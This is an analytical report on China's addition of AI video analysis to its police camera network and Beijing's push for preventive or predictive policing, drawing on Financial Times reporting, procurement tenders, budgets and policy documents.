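# China's AI upgrade of its police camera network and the push for predictive policing

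## What the Financial Times reported, and the camera network it describes

China's police use the largest surveillance camera network in the world, most of it installed in the 2010s. Local governments are now adding artificial intelligence software that interprets scenes, finds footage from a written description and alerts officers even when nobody is watching the screen. Eleanor Olcott (2026) described this upgrade in the Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* and tied it to pressure from Beijing for predictive policing, which uses data to estimate where or when trouble will occur, or who will cause it, so that police can act first.

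Olcott used more than a dozen procurement documents and interviewed people familiar with the contracts. The article gives budgets for 12 tenders (public notices inviting bids and listing what an authority wants to buy). Most of the industry sources are anonymous, including an executive and a salesperson at Hikvision, China's biggest maker of video surveillance equipment. The two named outside experts, political scientist Minxin Pei and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, discuss the surveillance system in general, not the contracts.

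The Financial Times found that local governments across the country are deploying cameras and servers that analyse video on the spot. Makers train these products to raise alerts for erratic driving, crowd build-ups, unauthorised entry or a person lingering by a bridge, and officers can search the footage by typing what they are looking for. Industry insiders told Olcott that the first deployments are concentrated in dense city areas, including around military sites and government buildings. The 12 budgets are modest, running from just under Rmb1 million to about Rmb10 million per district, while analysts put the cost of the first generation of hardware and installation at Rmb300 billion. Olcott infers that authorities are adding new functions to old infrastructure, following a 2024 directive from the minister of public security.

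Twelve tenders cannot yield a national total. If each had a budget of Rmb10 million, they would add up to Rmb120 million, or 0.04 per cent of what the first generation cost. The online magazine ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 procurement notices in 2020 and found that authorities in at least 998 counties had bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. Olcott's article also gives no measured accuracy for any product and no case in which someone verified a system's forecast of unrest. The best evidence of results comes from industry executives, who said that the upgrade saves a lot of time for police forces that already have it, notably in Hikvision's home city of Hangzhou. This claim comes from the selling side and concerns labour rather than forecasting accuracy. Later coverage mostly repeats the article and sometimes embellishes it. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into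 an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* says authorities are upgrading "millions of old cameras", a number Olcott does not give.

### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

The network grew out of a series of overlapping campaigns. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* dates the first, an urban video surveillance programme called Safe Cities, to 2003. Skynet, the national programme of police cameras in urban public places, followed two years later and was supposed to cover major districts, streets, schools and business centres around the clock. *The party's AI*, a 2025 study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), dates Skynet to 2011 instead. The difference matters little because local officials treated the campaigns as one continuing effort and often cited two of them in the same purchase notice. The technical turning point came in the 2010s, when advances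 in computer vision made face recognition reliable enough to run across many cameras.

Sharp Eyes, launched in 2015, extended the cameras to villages and aimed to link systems that different authorities had built separately. Its name comes from a Mao Zedong saying about the people's sharp eyes. The model was Pingyi, a county in Shandong province with a million residents and only about 300 police officers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Pingyi began installing cameras in 2013 and had more than 28,500 by 2016, with at least six in even the smallest villages. Residents could watch the live footage through a box on their television and press a button to summon the police, and one resident reported a collapsed manhole cover.

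According to ChinaFile, the 2015 policy document behind the national programme cited "safeguarding national security and social stability" as well as fighting crime. Officials wrote at the time that easier travel and new means of communication let people from different places band together and assemble illegally, which made violent crimes and "mass incidents", the official term for protests, strikes, riots and other collective unrest, harder to predict.

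The document set a target of 100 per cent coverage of key public areas by 2020, but "coverage" had no fixed meaning. Quartz's *Absolutely everywhere in Beijing is now covered by police video surveillance* reported that the city's police had put the number of cameras at just over 46,000 in August 2015 and announced that year that they had reached 100 per cent coverage. Officials in Shishan, a single township in Guangdong, estimated that they would need more than 33,000 cameras to fully cover its 330 square kilometres.

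No single body runs the camera network. The Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of China's police, oversaw Safe Cities and Skynet, while nine party and state bodies jointly issued the policy behind Sharp Eyes. The ministry answers to the Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. Agencies at much lower levels do the buying. ChinaFile counted more than 8,500 purchasing agencies in roughly 22,000 notices of awarded contracts. About 65 per cent of these agencies were public security bureaus, the local police authorities at province, city or county level.

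The resulting network was fragmented. ChinaFile wrote in 2020 that even the most sophisticated tracking might lose its target at a county line. The systems are still not fully connected. In a 2026 tender, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's Changning Branch said its video network could take in only the police's own cameras, and it asked bidders to connect it to the district's Sharp Eyes platform. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, see the turn to AI partly as a response to this fragmentation. They argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy beneath it, and they call AI "a workaround, not a restructuring".

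### What the older cameras could do

The core of the old system is face matching. Software compares each face a camera captures with a stored list of faces and raises an alarm if the resemblance passes a set threshold. Police in Luchuan, a county in Guangxi, wanted room for five such lists, each with its own type of alarm. A party commission in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a system with room for 999. The lists include fugitives and "key persons", whom the police single out for special monitoring. Key persons include former prisoners, people with serious mental illnesses, and petitioners, who take grievances against officials or others to higher authorities.

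Number plates work in much the same way, and dozens of notices called for an automatic alert when a car entered a town for the first time. In some of the systems that ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes, an officer could also select several snapshots of one person, and the software would map that person's route from the time and place of each.

In a well-known demonstration in December 2017, police in Guiyang, a city of 3.5 million, let the BBC reporter John Sudworth into their control room, entered his photograph into the system and sent him out to hide in the crowd. IBTimes UK's *Caught in 7 minutes flat* reports that they caught him in seven minutes. This was a single trial in the police's own city, and they had just taken his picture. The civil rights lawyer Xu Zhiyong, who had given up his mobile phone but still went out for meals and exercise, stayed hidden for nearly two months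 before police detained him in February 2020.

The old system was of little help when police had no picture to start from. An officer looking for a woman in a red hat had to watch the recordings. Pei told the Financial Times that the system is "reactive" and bad at working out the intentions of people the police are not already watching. Face recognition was also less common than its reputation suggests. When Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, its notice listed five as suitable for face recognition: three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

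Police have wanted automatic alerts for longer than the Financial Times account implies. Notices from before mid-2020 already asked for cameras that would raise an alarm at an "abnormal crowd gathering", and authorities in Zhejiang and Guangxi wanted alerts for a person pacing back and forth. Text search and chips powerful enough to run the analysis inside the camera are more clearly new.

### How many cameras

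Published estimates of the number of cameras in China range from 20 million to 2.76 billion. In September 2017, state television boasted of more than 20 million cameras in its documentary *Amazing China* (Mothership, 2017). That figure seems to cover only Skynet, since South China Morning Post's *China the most surveilled nation?* gives 20 million cameras for Skynet and 200 million for the whole country.

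Most of the larger numbers come from one market research firm, IHS Markit. TechNode's *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years* (2017) reported the firm's estimate of 176 million cameras in China for 2016 and its forecast of 626 million for 2020. Security Today's *Study* (2019) reported that the firm had counted 770 million cameras worldwide, with about 54 per cent of them, or roughly 416 million, in China. The firm projected 540 million in China by the end of 2021, fewer than it had earlier forecast for 2020. Chinascope, writing about a 2022 comparison by the research firm Comparitech, gives 626 million as the latest estimate of the number in place, but this is almost certainly the 2017 forecast.

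These totals cover much more than police cameras. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019) is based on the firm's tracking of annual camera shipments, so it includes cameras in shops and offices. Any total of this kind also depends on a guess at how long a camera lasts. City surveillance was the largest category in China in 2018, but not the only one. Journalists have often missed the distinction between police cameras and all cameras. Stephen Chen, in the South China Morning Post in 2018, gave Skynet itself 170 million cameras with another 400 million to come by 2020, which looks like the national total attributed to the police programme. Song's *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022* gives the highest figure, about two cameras for every inhabitant. It is so far from the rest that IDC, another market research firm, must have counted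 something else or counted badly.

Ryan and colleagues found no comprehensive official statistics against which to check any of this, probably because thousands of agencies buy cameras, private owners buy many more, and the authorities are secretive about the subject. ChinaFile suspects that officials removed surveillance notices for Xinjiang, the region where the state watches the Uyghur minority most closely, from the public procurement website or never posted them. One can say with some confidence that China has hundreds of millions of cameras under all owners, but nobody outside the government knows how many of them the police can view.

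### Four meanings of predictive policing

*Predictive Policing in China* (Sprick, 2019) takes the most common definition of predictive policing from a 2013 study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND defines it as the use of analytical techniques, mainly statistical, to identify likely targets for police intervention and so prevent crimes or solve past ones. A later definition by Meijer and Wessels narrows the targets to people or areas with an increased probability of criminal activity. Chinese officials use the idea more broadly. In 2019 Guo Shengkun, then the party's top official for law and order, told police, prosecutors and courts to make "prediction, forewarning and prevention" a core task. The risks he listed concerned political security, violent terrorism and social stability. Sprick found local projects at the time but no national programme.

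The phrase "predictive policing" covers at least four different activities. One is forecasting where crimes will happen, using software that marks the areas where new crimes are most likely based on the times and locations of past ones. Police can compare the forecasts with what happens afterwards, although crime records partly reflect where officers were already looking.

Flagging a scene in progress is hardly prediction. The software analyzes live video and sends an alert seconds or minutes before things get worse. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that flags incidents as they start to develop and goes back over the footage of any it missed. Such alerts are the easiest of the four to test, since an officer can check the video to see whether the software was right.

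In 2017, police in a district of Harbin, in the north-east, wanted software that would learn from old case files and then "classify and make predictions about all people" to find potential terrorists. Human Rights Watch's *China Police Big Data Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017) documented police platforms that were supposed to analyse people's past activities and warn officers about their future ones. Such systems may be hard to build. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) described a Chinese company that struggled to develop this kind of predictive technology while American restrictions were in force.

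The most ambitious version of predictive policing is forecasting unrest, or warning that a protest may form before anyone has gathered. China Media Project found companies and state institutions proposing to feed AI models with data from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. Such forecasts are very difficult to check, because if police step in and no protest follows, either they prevented it or it was never going to happen. The New York Times investigation *An Invisible Cage* raised this problem about Chinese policing in general.

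Olcott's article opens with the power to "predict potential unrest in real time", but the products it later describes flag scenes in progress, such as a crowd that has already formed.

### Advertised, bought, in use, shown to work

Vendors and local officials both gain from making these systems sound better than they are. Vendors want contracts, and local officials, as Ryan and colleagues point out, want to look advanced and in step with national priorities, so some of the abilities that Chinese sources describe may be only marketing or propaganda. State media once claimed that Skynet could scan the entire population in one second with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Dahlia Peterson of CSET replied that such claims ignore "glaring technical limitations".

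*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that exhibitors at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 offered cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". These claims are evidence of what firms think police want to hear, but the firms may never sell the cameras.

Evidence that police bought something is firmer. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the research group C4ADS, values government records because they document the state's own purchasing decisions. But a tender proves only that an office wanted something, and an award notice only that a company won the contract. Neither shows whether officers use the product. Wang said of the police data platforms Human Rights Watch had investigated that the researchers could document equipment purchases but knew much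 less about whether the police had actually combined their data.

To show that a system works, someone without a stake in it would have to measure, under ordinary conditions, how many real cases it catches and what share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Even a single success is hard to confirm. When police found Xu Zhiyong, outsiders could not tell whether face recognition had played any part, and Wang compared finding definitive proof in such cases to looking for "a needle in the sea".

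## Why Beijing wants police to act earlier, and how the order travels down

Chinese police leaders wanted to anticipate trouble long before they had AI. Schwarck (2017), in *Behind the Golden Shield*, traces the effort to poor intelligence. In the 1980s and 1990s, each operational department of the Ministry of Public Security ran its own intelligence office. These offices discarded or withheld whatever did not help their own cases, partly for fear of benefiting rivals. Chinese analysts mocked the product as "small intelligence", which could neither forecast threats nor guide strategy. Market reform made the problem worse by weakening the work unit, the employer through which the party had monitored city residents, and by letting people move around far more freely.

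In 2004 China's police chiefs agreed on a plan for a police intelligence system modelled on intelligence-led policing, a British method from the 1990s. Under this method, analysts pool information from every department and assess where crime or disorder is likely, and commanders deploy officers accordingly. The police set up intelligence departments at central, provincial, city and county level, and one Chinese researcher counted 28,000 analysts in 2015. The method was also expected to save labour, which mattered to forces short of officers.

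Shortly before he retired in October 2017, Meng Jianzhu, head of the party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest political body, on using AI to predict threats to social order. Schwarck does not report any order that came out of the briefing. A campaign for "smart policing" also began that year. The blog netaskari, in *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, describes it as a push to make provincial bureaus digitise and merge their records so that officers could search them and look for predictive patterns.

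Schwarck thought the reforms were working and that central control of intelligence gave every department access to the same information. But ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which drew on purchasing records, judged the coordination of local systems "partial at best" and their usefulness uncertain.

### Which directive the Financial Times means

The Financial Times traces the current upgrade to a 2024 directive from Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security. Olcott writes that Wang called on police authorities to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing by building more advanced AI into surveillance technology. The article does not give the directive's title or exact date.

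A national meeting of police chiefs on 14 January 2024 decided that local forces would do more to support front-line officers with big data, according to South China Morning Post's *China's police pledge to build 'new quality combat capacity'*. Police departments then promised to build "new quality combat capacity", a phrase Wang had coined for modernising the police through technology. It echoes "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's slogan for economic growth through advanced technology.

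The January programme is the most likely candidate, but the match is imperfect. The newspaper's account is about big data and hardly mentions AI. State news agency Xinhua's *China's police chief stresses modernization of public security work* (2024), an English summary of Wang's speech, doesn't mention technology and lists political security, social stability, economic development and police reform. The other large police gathering of 2024, a national conference in late May, fits less well because Chen Wenqing, who by then held Meng's old post, gave the main address. Wang may also have issued an internal document that never became public.

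If so, "predictive policing" is probably the newspaper's term for what Chinese officials call preventive policing, which is a wider idea. An officer who calms a quarrel between neighbours is doing preventive policing without forecasting anything. The programme covered politics from the start, as the ministry's list of risks included political rumours and "disruptive and subversive activities by domestic and foreign hostile forces" as well as phone scams and offshore gambling.

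### "Professional + mechanism + big data"

Officials gave the programme a formula, "professional + mechanism + big data". Liu Peng (2024), of the People's Public Security University in Beijing, explains it in *Research on the New Quality Public Security Combat Capabilities*. "Professional" refers to trained specialists, who generate the force's strength. "Mechanism" is the arrangement that distributes this strength by joining intelligence, command and action in one chain. "Big data" multiplies it, provided police collect records properly, clean them, keep them secure and let local stations use them. For example, software might detect that a wanted man's car has entered the city, an intelligence desk would check the match, and a command centre would send the nearest patrol.

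Liu names three abilities that the model should produce: actively finding threats, "absolute control", and assembling tight evidence. Statistical forecasting is not among them. Most of the formula is about getting existing information to the right officer quickly, which the intelligence reforms of 2004 were already supposed to do.

Sha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Current Status and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Application in Police Law Enforcement* that the May 2024 conference called for faster work on this model and for AI throughout police work. Xinhua's *Xi urges modernizing public security work* (2024) mentions neither. It reports that Chen told the police to "spare no efforts in preventing risks" and to strengthen the force through reform. English summaries of such meetings are short, so the omission does not prove much, but it does show that Beijing advertised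 little of the technical programme abroad.

The government's annual work report of March 2024 introduced a separate economic initiative, "AI+", to spread AI through every sector. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes how the recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan later made it formal policy and treated AI as a general-purpose technology. Although AI+ was never mainly about policing, it gave police bureaus that wanted smarter cameras a second national slogan to put in their applications.

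A general rise in crime does not explain the timing. *Efforts to modernize nation's public security work encouraged* (Xu, 2024) reports ministry figures showing that the number of criminal cases filed in 2023 was 12.9 per cent lower than in 2019, and that theft, robbery and fraud had fallen by 31.4 per cent. Police count these cases themselves and have reasons to want a low number, but if the leadership believed the figures, it was not responding to a crime wave.

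### The attacks on crowds

The Financial Times links the upgrade to a rise in sporadic street violence. The deadliest attack was on 11 November 2024 in the southern city of Zhuhai, where a 62-year-old man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre. Police put the toll at 35 dead and 43 injured and said he was angry about his divorce settlement. Five days later a 21-year-old former student killed eight people with a knife at a vocational college in Wuxi, in the east. Police said he had failed his exams and resented his pay as an intern. On 19 November a driver hit pupils and parents outside a primary school in Changde, in Hunan province, and injured 30. Smaller attacks had occurred earlier that autumn, including one on 30 September in which three people were stabbed to death in a Shanghai supermarket.

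Cases like these show the weakness of a system that matches faces against lists, because a bitter divorce or a failed exam does not normally put someone on a list. Minxin Pei, the political scientist who called the old system reactive, told Olcott that the incidents exposed "the limits of China's current surveillance apparatus".

A record would not necessarily have helped, though. The man who fatally stabbed a ten-year-old Japanese boy near his school in Shenzhen in September 2024 had come to police attention in 2015 and 2019, according to local media. It is also unclear how much the new cameras would have helped. In Zhuhai, an alert for erratic driving would have gone out when the car was already close to the crowd. Stopping the driver earlier would have required someone to know about his grievance and take it seriously, which is why the attacks also led officials to screen individuals for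 signs of risk.

Pei doubts that cameras are central to Chinese surveillance. In an essay on the country's domestic spies, he complains that attention to high technology has led many people to think the party-state relies mostly on it. If he is right, better cameras address only part of the weakness he described to the Financial Times.

Wang's police chiefs met ten months before Zhuhai, so the worst attacks cannot have caused the programme. Olcott writes that Beijing began its push in 2024 to tackle the violence, but the worst attacks more plausibly added urgency to work already under way. After Zhuhai, Xi told local authorities to control risks at their source and settle disputes in time to prevent extreme cases.

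### From the Politburo to the five-year plan

Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo study session on 28 February 2025, where he called for public safety governance to shift towards prevention. *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*, an English translation by the American think tank CSIS, describes this as a move from "reactive response" to "proactive prevention". The Chinese text has only the second half of that contrast, so the translated wording is weak evidence that Xi shares Pei's diagnosis.

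Technology was a small part of what Xi asked for. He put political security first and wanted more volunteers watching over neighbourhoods. He also praised the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era practice of mobilising residents to deal with conflicts locally. He recommended modern technology for social governance in one clause, and named AI only as a hazard, in a list with food safety and natural disasters.

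The State Council, China's cabinet, was more direct about AI in August 2025, when it published a blueprint for AI+. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes it as an umbrella strategy with six fields of application rather than a single funding programme or technology project. In the passage on governance, the State Council calls for more AI in early warning for public safety and in the management of public order, as well as in workplace safety and disaster relief. An early warning system in this sense could be a flood sensor or a camera that counts people in a square. The blueprint makes police use of AI national policy but does not specify which systems police forces should install.

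At a police science and technology conference in December 2025, Wang called for more practical use of "digital intelligence" technology and better central design of police systems, according to the financial news service Zhitong Caijing (2025). In June 2026 his ministry issued a five-year plan for policing. Legal Daily's *Ministry of Public Security Issues Five-Year Plan for Policing* (2026) lists smart policing and modern equipment among the plan's priorities and says that large projects should drive the rest of the plan. The article gives no budget and no accuracy standard for any system.

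Prevention came up again in July 2026, when Wang met provincial police chiefs in Nanjing. According to Xinhua, he called for "active policing" and "preventive policing", and for a project to raise new quality combat capacity. He also wanted to move officers and resources down to local stations, so that the lowest level of the system would become its outpost.

Later that month the ministry described a warning system it already runs, which does not involve street cameras. Xinhua's *China's Social Stability Continues to Improve* (2026) reports that an official told a press conference police had built a risk model to detect new types of fraud. The model looks for signs such as frequent video calls with strangers and generates warnings for officers to act on. Fraud is easier to target this way than unrest because it leaves records of calls and payments, and victims often report it afterwards.

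### How a slogan becomes a purchase

Local police answer both to the police authority above them and to the party committee and government of their own area, which control much of their money. A national campaign for new cameras therefore depends on local leaders promising to install them and finding the money to do so.

The first promises came within weeks of the January 2024 meeting. Yuan Qinhua, the police chief of Jiangxi province, pledged to prioritize political risks, especially online and at universities, and to build a "risk prevention system". His list also included large events and mental health services. Song Jiayi, the police chief of Pingshan county in Hebei province, said combining data would turn passive policing into "active, preventive, smart, and integrated" policing. An official told Beijing's delegation that the capital should hold to "the security bottom line of not having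 large-scale public gatherings".

Police in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu, ran a pilot project in which they monitored 494 cameras around one residential compound from a central command room, and they promised to extend the model across the city. As the South China Morning Post describes it, the system still relied on people watching screens. But a pilot like this gives officials a concrete version of "preventive policing", with a number of cameras, a command room and a list of equipment that they can budget for and put out to tender.

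Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a similar process in Chinese industrial policy, where central AI targets "cascade" into local mandates. But in industry the state also invests directly, through more than 2,000 government funds, whereas the tenders in the Financial Times show police and local governments buying district by district. Some of these governments have been late paying for surveillance contracts.

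Targets can keep a campaign going after officials stop making speeches about it, as the goal of 100 per cent camera coverage did in the 2010s. The 2026 policing plan requires monitoring and evaluation, but Legal Daily does not say what the ministry will measure. Its choice will affect what local forces buy, because a police chief can report how many cameras have AI far more easily than how many warnings were correct, and the second figure may be embarrassing.

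Pressure also reaches the police through their suppliers. A person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott that the government had made it very clear that companies must put more AI into their cameras. If manufacturers comply, a district that only wants to replace worn-out equipment may end up with AI functions it never planned to buy.

Officers may not use the AI systems bought for them. Sha and colleagues surveyed 180 officers in one Chinese city and interviewed 20 of them. The officers described better data sharing and analysis but were not very willing to use AI themselves, which the researchers blamed on poor management and training. In an experiment in another city, 200 officers trusted AI more on objective tasks than on ones that called for judgement, and showing them a moderate amount of the algorithm's reasoning narrowed the gap. Two cities cannot represent the whole country,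 but the gap is relevant because the new systems are supposed to help officers decide whether a stranger intends harm, which is about as subjective as police work gets.

### A workaround for a divided bureaucracy

In a RAND study published on 30 November 2026, Rinaldi and Mei use "intelligentization" to mean the integration of AI into internal security work. They call it a workaround because Beijing is adding AI platforms on top of the existing offices rather than merging agencies or giving one of them the power to make the others share information. The platforms are meant partly to give the central government a better view of what happens at lower levels.

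The history largely supports them. Police leaders complained about hoarded information in 2004, and "smart policing" was supposed to fix the same problem in 2017. The problem remained in 2024, when Ren Yunhao and Wang Xin published *Value Co-creation Drives the Development of New Quality Public Security Combat Capacity*. They used game theory to study when police bodies choose to share data, and found that the double chain of command influences the choice. They advised weakening the traditional hierarchy. The ministry funded this research, so people inside the police system have told it that software alone will not be enough.

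However, "workaround" describes the AI phase better than the whole period. The intelligence departments of the 2000s were a real reorganisation, with new staff and regular meetings where departments compared information. They improved the flow of information but did not end the rivalry, which suggests that restructuring does not solve the problem quickly either.

Rinaldi and Mei also warn that the push, meant to remove old vulnerabilities, may create new ones. The Chinese studies suggest what some of these might be. A platform that depends on rival offices for its data will miss whatever they withhold, and the dashboard in Beijing may not show the gap. Local officers who distrust the software may ignore a correct warning, and those ordered to act on every alert may stop people who have done nothing.

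## What local police buy and what they pay

In June 2026 the Minhang district branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau invited bids for an AI system, with a budget of Rmb3.22 million. It wanted software to count people and cars at the Hongqiao transport hub, warn of crowds at school gates, recognise fights and find images from a written description. The tender also covered two servers to run the software, but no cameras.

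The district's procurement centre ran the bidding for the police. Registration opened on 9 June and online bidding closed on 30 June, after which a panel would score and rank the bids. The police then had 30 days from the award notice to sign a contract, and the winner had 90 days from signing to deliver. Acceptance, the formal check before a buyer takes over a system, was due about 24 weeks after signing. On that timetable, Minhang's police were unlikely to accept the system before the last days of 2026, so a tender can appear half a year before officers use what it buys.

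Price counts for 10 of the 100 points in Minhang's scoring of bids. The cheapest bidder gets all ten, and one that charges twice as much gets five. Written plans and the proposed design of the functions account for 67 points, and the other 23 go to after-sales service, past contracts, certificates and staff. No points depend on measured accuracy, and bidders do not have to demonstrate their software.

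### Why Hikvision leaves the bidding to others

Olcott found that distributors of Hikvision equipment, rather than Hikvision itself, bid for the contracts. ChinaFile likewise found that authorities mostly award surveillance contracts to third parties, which buy the equipment and supply it to the government. The manufacturers' names may appear only deep in the annexes to a procurement notice, if at all.

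The terms of the tenders help to explain why. Minhang wants at least two of the winner's staff on site, and an engineer there within four hours when a fault needs a visit. A local firm can promise this more easily than a manufacturer with customers nationwide. Hikvision already has a sales network of 2,400 partners worldwide, according to *Surveillance Tech Series*, a study by the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP), an advocacy group. Procurement rules also discourage a manufacturer from competing with its own dealers. If several bidders offer the same brand for the main product, they count as one bidder and only the one with the highest score can win. When the police in Pudong, another Shanghai district, sought servers in April 2026, the optional documents included a letter from the manufacturer authorising the bidder to sell its products.

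Telecom companies have a different advantage, because police cameras need data lines and they own the lines. Police in Dongxing, a city on the Vietnamese border, rent circuits for Skynet that must be separate from the internet and available 99.9 per cent of the time. Few other kinds of company could supply them. Minhang also accepts bids from local branches of telecom companies, while most other firms have to bid through their head company. Telecom companies also get work maintaining the equipment. In 2024 the Jintan branch of the Changzhou Public Security Bureau, in Jiangsu province, hired the systems integration company of Jiangsu Mobile, a telecom operator, to maintain 3,008 traffic surveillance devices.

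In December 2022 the Changzhou Public Security Bureau put out to tender a Rmb15.88 million contract that combined equipment, software and network connections. Cameras and other street equipment accounted for 28 per cent of the total, a video-sharing platform for 27 per cent, connecting cameras outside the police's own network for 22 per cent, and renting fibre lines for 9 per cent. The rest went on back-end equipment and maintenance software. The contract lists Hikvision cameras, but the contractor was Zhongdian Hongxin, an integrator, which is a company that combines other firms' products into a working system.

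### Yaodu and Datong

Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, is at the bottom of the price range in the Financial Times article. It set aside Rmb900,000 for 175 high-definition cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system" that is supposed to detect abnormal behaviour and trigger alerts. This comes to about Rmb5,100 per camera, including software.

Much of that sum probably pays for things other than the camera itself. A 2026 price list for refitting an office building in Shanghai includes a camera from Uniview, a competitor of Hikvision, for Rmb953. If Yaodu's budget were divided like Changzhou's, the equipment on the street would cost about Rmb1,440 per camera. An outdoor camera also needs power, a data connection and something to mount it on, and Olcott does not say which of these the town's budget covers.

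The phrase "abnormal behaviour" is ambiguous. The Uniview camera, which costs Rmb953, captures faces, detects when someone crosses a line or enters a marked area, and measures how crowded a place is. A town could describe these functions as abnormal behaviour detection, but it could also use the phrase for something much harder, such as recognising that a person on a bridge is thinking of jumping. It is unclear from the price which of these Yaodu wanted.

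Police in Datong issued a tender for a long list of Hikvision products, including AI cameras trained to identify a person's gender, posture and clothing. The industry calls this "structuring". Software converts the image of a passer-by into something like a row in a table, with columns for details such as gender and coat colour, so that an officer can filter thousands of rows instead of watching video. Olcott doesn't give the budget or the number of cameras for Datong, so the price per camera cannot be calculated.

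Other police forces buy similar equipment. In May 2026 police in Yuzhou, in Henan province, sought to buy a "holographic portrait sensing unit" for their vehicle registration office. The unit is a two-lens camera that photographs people and vehicles and analyses their attributes. The same list includes 160 ordinary two-megapixel dome cameras. Changzhou's Hikvision cameras were already "fully structured" in the contract tendered in 2022, more than a year before Wang Xiaohong's campaign. The Datong tender is therefore better evidence of an existing function spreading than of police acquiring a new one.

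### What other police forces budgeted in 2026

Several police forces besides Minhang and Pudong published tenders the same year with budgets in Olcott's range of just under Rmb1 million to about Rmb10 million: the Shanghai airport police, the city's rail and bus police, its Huangpu district police and police in the Henan city of Xuchang.

| Buyer | Budget (Rmb million) | Main purchase |
|---|---|---|
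| Airport police | 1.84 | Hardware for a new video-sharing platform |
| Pudong | 2.40 | Eight video analysis nodes and one storage node |
| Xuchang | 2.62 | Equipment for searching large volumes of video |
| Minhang | 3.22 | Alert and search software, two servers |
| Huangpu | 3.50 | Maintenance and inspection of an existing system |
| Rail and bus police | 4.26 | Subsystem for connecting video |

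Most of this money is for computing, connections and upkeep, which supports Olcott's conclusion that police are adding functions to the network they already have. But five of the six buyers are in Shanghai, one of China's richest cities, so they are weak evidence for what a poor county in Gansu can afford.

China has roughly 2,800 county-level units, including counties, urban districts and small cities. If each issued one tender like those reported by the Financial Times, the total would be between about Rmb3 billion and Rmb28 billion, or 1 to 9 per cent of the Rmb300 billion that analysts estimate the first generation cost.

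This is only a rough estimate. Olcott's 12 tenders are not a random sample, and they may come from places with more interest in AI or more money than the rest. Some districts will buy nothing and others will buy repeatedly. Yaodu is a town, so the county above it may contain several more towns with their own budgets. The Rmb300 billion also covers several years of building, while the tenders cover only the start of the upgrade, and a person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott they expected government investment to increase rapidly. But even if every county-level unit issued three tenders of Rmb10 million each, the total would still be only Rmb84 billion, or 28 per cent of the first generation's cost.

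### New cameras or new servers

A police force that wants AI analysis can replace its cameras with ones that analyse video themselves, or keep the old cameras and send their video to new servers nearby, which the Financial Times calls "AI PCs". A Hikvision salesperson told Olcott that some authorities were reluctant to replace everything because AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older equipment. ChinaFile's researcher Mareike Ohlberg, however, had predicted in the South China Morning Post's *In China, is Big Brother everywhere?* that equipment would become cheaper as technology advanced and that authorities would use the savings to cover more ground. She may still be right that any given function gets cheaper, as the Rmb953 camera suggests, but manufacturers keep adding new functions to their most expensive cameras.

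At these prices, servers are a cheaper upgrade than new cameras wherever there are many cameras. Replacing the 28,500 cameras in Pingyi, the model county for Sharp Eyes, at Yaodu's price would cost about Rmb147 million, nearly 15 times the largest budget in the Financial Times sample. Pudong's order for nine nodes will cost no more than Rmb2.4 million, the price of 467 cameras at Yaodu's rate. The nodes are better value if they can analyse video from more than 467 existing cameras as well as new cameras would. Processing video locally can also cut authorities' cloud computing bills.

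Most of the current cameras date from the mid-2010s, and years of hot, humid summers have damaged many of them. A district with failing cameras will have to replace some of them, however much it spends on servers. In 2026 the government of Anting, a town in Shanghai, tried a third option and sought a contractor to upgrade 355 camera feeds as a service. This kind of contract can turn a large purchase into a series of smaller payments, which suits a town with little cash.

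Local governments need such arrangements because Beijing orders more surveillance than it pays for. According to China Digital Times figures cited in ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, the central government gave Sharp Eyes projects Rmb3.1 billion between the programme's launch in 2015 and the end of 2017. That is about 1 per cent of the estimated cost of the first generation. Xiamen, a wealthy port city, received Rmb23 million to build and upgrade video-sharing platforms. In Shawan, a county in Xinjiang, officials looked for ways to get more out of their camera posts, and a feasibility study suggested adding street lights and LED screens that could show advertisements.

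Some local governments with tight budgets have paid their surveillance suppliers late or not at all. Hikvision, which used to take lucrative contracts with the Xinjiang authorities, announced in 2024 that it was pulling out of five contracts there. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Olcott that payment problems had triggered the decision. That account comes from one anonymous source, and money may not have been the only reason, because the contracts had also exposed Hikvision to accusations that it was helping to persecute the Uyghurs.

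Selling through distributors gives a manufacturer such as Hikvision some protection, because the distributor owes it for the cameras and has to collect from the police itself, unless the two have agreed to share the risk. Even under an ordinary contract, the wait for payment can be long. Huangpu's police pay half the price of their maintenance contract after signing and the rest only after the work is finished and audited. A small firm has to cover its costs until then, which is much easier for a state-owned telecom operator. Late payment by governments may therefore push more of this business towards the telecom companies, although nobody has published figures that would show such a shift.

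### What the larger datasets add

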